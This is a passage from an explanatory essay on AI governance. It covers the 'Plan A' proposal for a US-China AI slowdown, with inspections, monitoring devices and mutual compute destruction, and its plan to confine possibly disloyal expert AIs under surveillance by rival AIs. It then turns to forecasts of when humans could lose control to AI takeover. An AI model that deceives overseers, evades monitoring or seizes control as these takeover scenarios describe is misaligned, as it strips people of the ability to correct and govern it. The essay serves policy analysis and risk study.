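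Inspectors from several countries would watch the sites, helped by devices that intercept data passing between chips. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Alexander thinks the technology needs another year or two of work.

The last safeguard in the proposal is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each government holds a switch that can disable the other's new data centres. In case somebody sabotages the switches, the United States builds its data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival could seize or destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. Both countries keep the computing power they had before the deal, so if it collapses, they should be roughly back where they started.

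### Conditions for lifting the limits

The plan uses the pause to find out how to make AI trustworthy. At first, researchers assume that their expert-level AIs may be disloyal, so they confine the AIs to guarded data centres, have AIs from rival companies watch them, and hire people to attack the defences. They then use these AIs to develop better ones, and perhaps eventually systems whose good behaviour they can prove mathematically. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could finish this work by themselves in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could do it in a few years.

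Once experts are very confident in the result, perhaps around 2040 by the authors' guess, governments give AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Presidents and legislatures still make policy, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. In the story, superintelligence follows soon after. If the research isn't finished, the pause can continue, and Alexander would accept waiting until 2100.

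Even if Plan A succeeded, people would therefore give AI a form of control around 2040 that they might be unable to take back. They would do so by choice, after ten years of preparation, rather than lose control in a race.

A very long pause would be hard to maintain. Alexander notes that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would also gradually make secret training easier. He concludes that the plan must achieve its aims within a decade or two.

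### Growth under the slowdown

The slowdown limits AI's abilities, but the economy still grows faster than any in history. American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, which would multiply it about 60-fold in seven years. At 3% a year, it would grow by less than a quarter over the same period. Countries agree to let their economies double at most once a year, partly so that neither side can outgrow the other. If the United States grew at 150% a year and China at 100%, the American economy would grow about ninefold relative to China's within a decade.

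Only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. Everyone receives a citizen's dividend, which Alexander puts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The dividend rises faster than output because the government ties it to the production of computing power.

*Plan A by AI 2040* describes 30% to 60% annual growth as more likely. Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, doubts that growth will reach even 50% in 2032. He argues that the scenario moves too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal and well integrated into businesses. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that very fast growth follows once AI fully automates the production of chips and robots. It doesn't show that factories, mines and power stations could be fully automated by the early 2030s.

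As the employment figure shows, the plan delays superintelligence but not the gradual disempowerment that could follow once AI does most ordinary work. Kokotajlo recognises the danger that governments will care less about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". For protection, the plan relies on the dividend and on competition among AI companies in many countries, but governments would have to keep paying the dividend.

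### How a pause could make a later takeoff faster

If the deal holds, delay gives ten more years for safety research and enough time to pass even a law that takes as long as the EU's AI Act did. Delay alone doesn't slow the final stage. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry wood. The world's computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, far more chips would be available for an intelligence explosion.

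How much faster the explosion would be depends on how strongly computing power speeds up research. Davidson uses the group's estimate that ten times the computing power makes an explosion five times as fast. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he guessed about three times as fast. The table applies both estimates to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Year the deal breaks down | Computing power relative to 2030 | Length if each tenfold increase brings a fivefold speed-up | Length if it brings a threefold speed-up |
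|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 6 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

The shortest times are hard to believe because experiments and training runs take time. But even six weeks would leave governments far less time to react than a year would. Researchers would also keep publishing dangerous methods that nobody was allowed to use, and a country that left the deal could adopt them all immediately. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion.

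Destroying the new data centres would solve much of this problem, but Davidson doubts that governments would do it. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would lose its own in return, leaving both countries with only the chips from before the deal. The United States would go from having a little under twice China's computing power to having ten times as much. China would also lose a large part of its economy, so it would act only if it feared uncontrolled AI more than losing the race. Nuclear deterrence is less demanding for governments, because each side keeps the peace by doing nothing.

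Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could attack the data centres of a country that broke the deal, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would leave an extremely dangerous decision to AI, even though the plan is meant to keep people in control.

He prefers to start by freezing the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add data centres later if this went badly, but persuading owners to destroy existing ones would be very hard. The disadvantages are that algorithms leak more easily than chips and that the resulting AI might be harder to understand.

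Whether a faster explosion is worse depends on what would have happened without the plan. If an uncontrolled explosion in 2030 would almost certainly have killed everyone, a faster one in 2035 adds little danger. If a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion, the build-up could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist. *Plan A by AI 2040* adds that safety depends on both the explosion's speed and how well people understand AI when it starts, and that several years of open research would improve that understanding.

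### Political will, secret projects and state power

The authors know that politicians may ignore them, but Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it was still worth recommending what would be good. He later regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because Chinese progress builds largely on American progress and would slow too.

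China may not want a deal. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity, and may not believe that trailing by eight months in AI will make it powerless. One of the authors replies that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement.

Another objection in the same critique is that the plan details how to punish violations but not how to decide what counts as one. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI learn on the job, American regulators want to ban the method, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree. Governments would be reluctant to give a rival power over their economies without a better procedure. The author who replied invited critics to propose one and argued that even this arrangement would be better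 than the present situation.

Secret projects are another concern. In the scenario, one has chips equivalent to 500,000 H100s, about a 200th of what the world was using for AI research at the start of 2029. If research becomes three times slower with each tenfold cut in chips, this project would need more than 12 years to do a year's work at the early-2029 pace. Leaked algorithms would shorten that. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team disagreed about secret projects and remains very uncertain. Consumer devices could eventually provide another source of chips, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If production of these devices seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, the plan might limit it or require the devices to use chips that can't train AI.

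Krier sees the plan as effectively nationalisation, with officials deciding which research to allow and how many chips and robots to make. A reader of the announcement objects that an American government frightened enough to make this deal would take over the companies instead. The authors say that the companies stay private, that more of them become leading developers, and that the president can already block a model's release. The export order against Anthropic in June supports the last point, but it does not show that adding to that power would be safe. One of the authors conceded that greater government involvement is a disadvantage for people who expect governments to misuse it.

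Privacy is a more specific concern. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, only about 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve customers with a guarantee that nobody keeps their data, compared with 100 billion without one. People would use AI to run businesses and political campaigns, so a government with access to records of that use could learn almost anything. The author who replied said the plan would still work with a much larger private share. That would make it less intrusive, but someone would still have to enforce the guarantee against the inspecting governments.

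Delay also harms people who need what AI might invent. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers", and Alexander imagines the plan bringing a cure for cancer in 2035 instead of an uncontrolled transformation in 2033. If progress is as fast as they expect, a patient might wait a few years longer. But if there was never going to be an intelligence explosion, the limits could delay treatments for little benefit. Krier adds that people learn about AI by building it, and would know much less today if they had stopped at GPT-2. Kokotajlo's group agrees, so they would keep improving AI up to the most capable systems they think people can control.

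### A stricter treaty

Researchers at MIRI have drafted an international agreement that would forbid superintelligence until somebody can develop it safely, with no target year. Like Plan A, it assumes the United States and China don't trust each other, so it relies on tracking chips and checking how they are used. Article VII of one version lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use, and rerunning declared computations to see whether the results match. An international agency would carry out these checks, whereas Plan A leaves each country to regulate its own companies while other countries watch.

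Plan A and MIRI's agreement differ more in how far they let AI advance. Plan A allows AI to reach the level of top human experts and then uses it for safety research. MIRI's agreement would stop dangerous advances much earlier but let people keep using existing AI. MIRI accepts that this gives up useful inventions and the American lead, and that it creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though it thinks a race would create more of that risk.

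Stopping earlier leaves more room for error and avoids relying on expert-level AI that may be disloyal. *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that such a halt would probably be unstable, because slower growth would make it less popular, enforcing a ban on research could require intrusive surveillance, and a secret project would be more dangerous if everyone else had stopped.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

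Support for slowing down grew inside the companies during 2026. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about a thousand employees had signed a petition asking for governments to be able to slow AI development and coordinate with other countries. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

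On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A limit set by law would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

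A company can also delay its own products. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision shows that a safety test can stop a valuable product, but OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Holding back a release also doesn't stop a company from using AI for its own research, which Plan A is mainly meant to limit.

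After a summit in September, the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November Donald Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said in its account of the talks that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

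A channel for reporting incidents could help if one country's AI agent accidentally attacked the other's computers. Plan A would require much more, including foreign inspectors in research data centres and a switch that lets a rival disable those centres. Later in November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

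## Working out a date for the point of no return

Several forecasters have estimated when people could lose control of AI. Their answers range from early 2027 to never, and they attach different conditions and mean different things by "control".

### What forecasters have said

The earliest date comes from Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. After METR reported on Anthropic in November 2026, Lifland wrote that he felt "very worried" that "humanity might no longer be in control of our future" within 3 to 12 months, as thezvi quotes him, which means between February and November 2027. He gave no probability. February is also his group's earliest estimate for a superhuman AI researcher, so for control to be lost that month, people would have to lose it almost as soon as such a system existed.

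Paul Christiano, who proposed the four-year-doubling definition of a slow takeoff, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and "meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months". He was speaking for himself in a series of public lectures. By a takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals would run the world as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person fighting the US military. If companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, he would expect about even odds of a takeover. He added that any figure is somebody's opinion, because no model or set of past cases can supply one.

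The windows aren't meant to be exact. In the second lecture Christiano spoke of "material risk" within six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview, he gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slows down. Allowing for a possible slowdown, he thought the risk of losing control in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", as quoted in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). In an earlier interview with Patel, he had put the chance of very powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

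In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo says people will probably lose control in "a couple years" unless somebody substantially slows the AI companies. On thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it "a realistic possibility, although unlikely" that humanity will pass the full point of no return, or lose control in practice, during 2027. Mother Jones describes the idea that the government will be overthrown by May 2027 as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover. Most of them expect the extreme risks to be a few years away and don't think they are inevitable.

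Others expect no such point, or at least none soon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Ege Erdil thinks a runaway software explosion is unlikely in the next three years.

Scott Alexander gives the most usable numbers, on Astral Codex Ten. He defines the point of no return as the date after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He gives a 25% chance that this comes less than three years after human-level AI, 50% for less than ten years and 75% for less than fifty. His definition concerns what AI could do, so the date could pass harmlessly if no AI wanted to hurt anyone, whereas Christiano's definition of takeover requires AI to actually take charge.

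### Adding the stages together

A date for the point of no return can be built from four parts:

point of no return = arrival of human-level AI + takeoff + adoption lag − lead time

The first three give the date when AI has enough ability and authority that people can't take control back. The lead time is how long a remedy takes to work after people decide to start it. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on why to subtract it from that date. In climate change, the damage can come long after the emissions that cause it, so Ord thinks people should focus on the time when they can still act rather than the time of the disaster.

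The table uses two lead times, one year for a narrow law like California's and five years for a broad one. For the AI Futures Project, human-level AI arrives at the start of 2028, in line with the group's November forecast. The one-year takeoff is an assumption, and the adoption lag is zero because the group fears a system that takes control without anyone granting it authority. The result, 2029, is close to Kokotajlo's "couple years".

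| Inputs | Arrival | Takeoff | Adoption lag | Control lost | Latest start, one-year law | Latest start, five-year law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2028 | 1 year | 0 | 2029 | 2028 | 2024 |
| Alexander, one stage after another | 2034 | 4 years | 10 years | 2048 | 2047 | 2043 |
| Alexander, stages at the same time | 2034 | 4 years | 10 years | 2044 | 2043 | 2039 |
| Erdil, if AI is already doing the work | 2040 | 0 | 0 | 2040 | 2039 | 2035 |
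| Erdil, if AI is only able to do it | 2040 | 0 | 10 years | 2050 | 2049 | 2045 |

Alexander starts both gaps at the arrival of human-level AI, so adding them counts some years twice. AI would keep improving while companies were still adopting earlier versions. If the gaps overlap completely, only the longer one matters, which gives 2044. That agrees with his direct estimate of ten years between human-level AI and the point of no return, although he calls it a "hand-wavey" attempt to multiply some of his other estimates.

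Erdil's median of 2040 is for "full automation". If that means AI will be doing the work by then, the date already includes the adoption lag. If it means only that AI could do the work, adding Alexander's ten-year lag moves the date to 2050. Erdil doesn't forecast a loss of control in either case, so his rows show only when the conditions for one might exist. According to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about how well AI systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them.

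The AI Futures Project's inputs therefore put the point of no return before 2040 whichever law is needed. Alexander's inputs do so only if the stages overlap and the remedy takes five years, and Erdil's do so only if full automation includes adoption. The date also depends on how long the remedy takes. On the AI Futures Project's inputs, it is already too late to start on a law that takes five years, but an order like the one against Anthropic in June, which took three days, could still work until shortly before the end of the shift, provided companies still controlled their models.

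### Why the medians can't simply be added

Each date in the table is a sum of middle estimates, which usually differs from the middle estimate of the total. Suppose two independent stages each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each is one year, so adding the medians gives two. But both stages are short only 36% of the time. The other 64% of the time, the total is at least 11 years, so the median total is 11.

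Alexander's forecasts have the same long tail. His medians add up to 2044, but if the gap doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives, and the probability is spread evenly within each of his ranges, the chance of passing the point of no return is only about 28% by the end of 2040 and about 34% by the end of 2044. The median is then around 2060.

That calculation changes if early arrival and a short gap go together, as they would if AI research turned out to be easy to speed up. If the earliest arrivals always had the shortest gaps, the median would return to 2044 and the chance by the end of 2040 would rise to 43%. Early arrival could instead go with a long gap, because offices, courts and ministries would be unprepared for human-level AI in 2027 but used to its predecessors by 2045. If the earliest arrivals always had the longest gaps, the chance by 2040 would be close to zero. Alexander's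 published figures don't show which of these is right.

### The claim as a chain of probabilities

Another method is to estimate a probability for each link instead of a date, assuming the earlier links have held, and then multiply the probabilities. As a purely illustrative example, suppose there is an 80% chance that human-level AI arrives early enough to matter by 2040, then a 60% chance that it greatly accelerates its own development, a 70% chance that people hand over enough decisions, a 60% chance that institutions respond too slowly, and a 50% chance that the result is irreversible by the end of 2040. The chance that all five happen is then about 10%.

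Halving any one of the five numbers cuts the answer to 5%, and halving all five cuts it to about 0.3%. So two people who differ moderately on every link can end up with answers more than thirty times apart, without any single large disagreement. The number of links also matters. Five links at 80% each give 33%, and ten give 11%, so dividing a story into smaller steps makes it look less likely unless the forecaster raises the probability of each step to match.

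The most serious mistake is to estimate each link separately and then multiply the estimates as if the links were independent. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to improve, and each of the five links has a 90% chance of holding if it is easy and 10% if it is hard. Each link then has a 50% chance on average, and multiplying the five averages gives 3%. The true figure is about 30%, because all five links hold 59% of the time in the easy case (0.9^5) and almost never in the hard one. The real links are probably connected in a similar way, since AI that improves quickly is more tempting to delegate to and also gives governments less time to respond. But some connections work in the other direction, since a frightening jump in ability might persuade governments to act.

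Forecasters can avoid the mistake by asking conditional questions. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. For one question, they supposed that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and estimated the chance that progress would then become more than three times as fast, so that every year brought as much improvement as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. Such an estimate can be used directly as the second link in the chain. But with only 18 respondents, the survey is a poor guide to what experts in general think.

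Christiano's figures for the next year can be multiplied in the same way. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence and a 50% chance that it takes control if it is built give a risk of about 17%. This is consistent with his statement that the risk would be "significantly more" than 10% if companies went ahead at full speed, though the two figures don't describe exactly the same situation.

### Whether the date needs an intelligence explosion

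The five-link chain covers only futures in which AI accelerates its own development. Suppose that without the acceleration the last three links have lower probabilities of 40%, 50% and 30%. Including these futures raises the total from 10% to 12%. Halving the chance of an acceleration from 60% to 30% then lowers the total only to about 8%, because steady progress can still lead to the same outcome.

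Noah Smith, an economics blogger, thinks steady AI progress deserves more attention than an intelligence explosion. On Noahpinion, he argues that at the current rate AI will become superhuman in most domains in "a fairly small number of years", but he doesn't specify a year. Nobody counts AI's recent leap in mathematics as an intelligence explosion, and Smith doubts that a real one would be more dangerous or even look very different.

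Steady progress is probably enough to reach human-level AI by 2040, even if Naam is right that AI does far worse on real work than on benchmarks. Suppose that at the end of 2026 AI can reliably do only one-hour tasks in real work, and that this length doubles once a year, much more slowly than METR's trend. The length would still reach 2,048 hours, about a working year, at the end of 2037, and about eight working years at the end of 2040. Progress could stop before then, but according to BetaKit, Christiano sees no evidence that it will slow in the next four years and thinks another ten years of progress is reasonably likely. It is less clear whether an AI that can do long tasks can do everything a skilled person does.

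People could still be in control in 2040 even if AI were superhuman by then. Smith's argument supports the arrival of superhuman AI by 2040 far more than it supports a loss of control by that date. If AI improved steadily, a government that needs five years to pass a law could pass one, see it fail and pass another before 2040. It couldn't pass even one during an intelligence explosion lasting 17 months. This lack of time to respond is the main reason an explosion would be more dangerous than steady progress, even if both led to equally capable AI.

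The steady route could still bring sudden changes. Citing research on electrification and computerised machines, Smith points out that a technology often does little for a business until it is useful enough to adopt, after which productivity rises very quickly and then levels off. If AI follows this pattern, a smooth rise in ability could lead to a sudden handover of decisions in insurance one year and in tax offices the next. Each regulator would have little warning, but those whose sectors changed later could learn from the earlier cases.

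Smith also thinks slowing down achieves little if an explosion is possible. Halving the pace of progress would delay an explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030, which he calls "small potatoes". He believes governments could manage a slowdown if they were scared enough, though not a halt. But five years matters more than he allows, because a broad law takes about that long, and the delay could determine whether the rules were in force when the explosion began.

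### Whether there is a single date

People may lose control gradually, but all these calculations treat control as something they either have or don't. A government might be able to stop the training of new models in 2028, only restrict their use in 2032, and only bargain over who receives the profits by 2036. Each loss would have its own date, and people with different priorities would disagree about which one was the point of no return.

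The vagueness has already caused confusion. One reader answered Lifland's warning by asking what would follow if people had already lost control three months earlier. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that some people use "losing control" as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean something milder, like gradual disempowerment. Mowshowitz, who quotes the exchange on thezvi, agrees that the loss will be gradual but still finds the idea of a point useful. Recursive self-improvement also has no exact starting moment, but people can usefully say whether it has begun.

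People may also recognise the date only after it has passed. The surest way to find out whether a government can still stop AI is to try, but nobody is likely to switch off a country's payment systems as an experiment. Christiano fears that neither companies' risk assessments nor governments are mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. According to thezvi, he adds that even a company that noticed the danger and held back a model might have it stolen. The chance to stop would then be lost despite the company's restraint. A forecast that control will last until 2035 therefore doesn't justify waiting until 2034 to act.

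Announcing a date can affect what happens. If each company and government believes that nobody can stop the others, each has a reason to keep going, and the belief comes true. But the forecasts with the nearest dates aren't evidence that slowing AI down is impossible, because they assume that nobody does it. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Kokotajlo qualifies his "couple years" with an "unless".

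Near dates can also push people to act, which can do harm if the dates are wrong. Someone who gives up a ten-year research project because they expect humans to lose control by 2028 will have done so needlessly if the real date is 2045. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it works only when the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they happen later.
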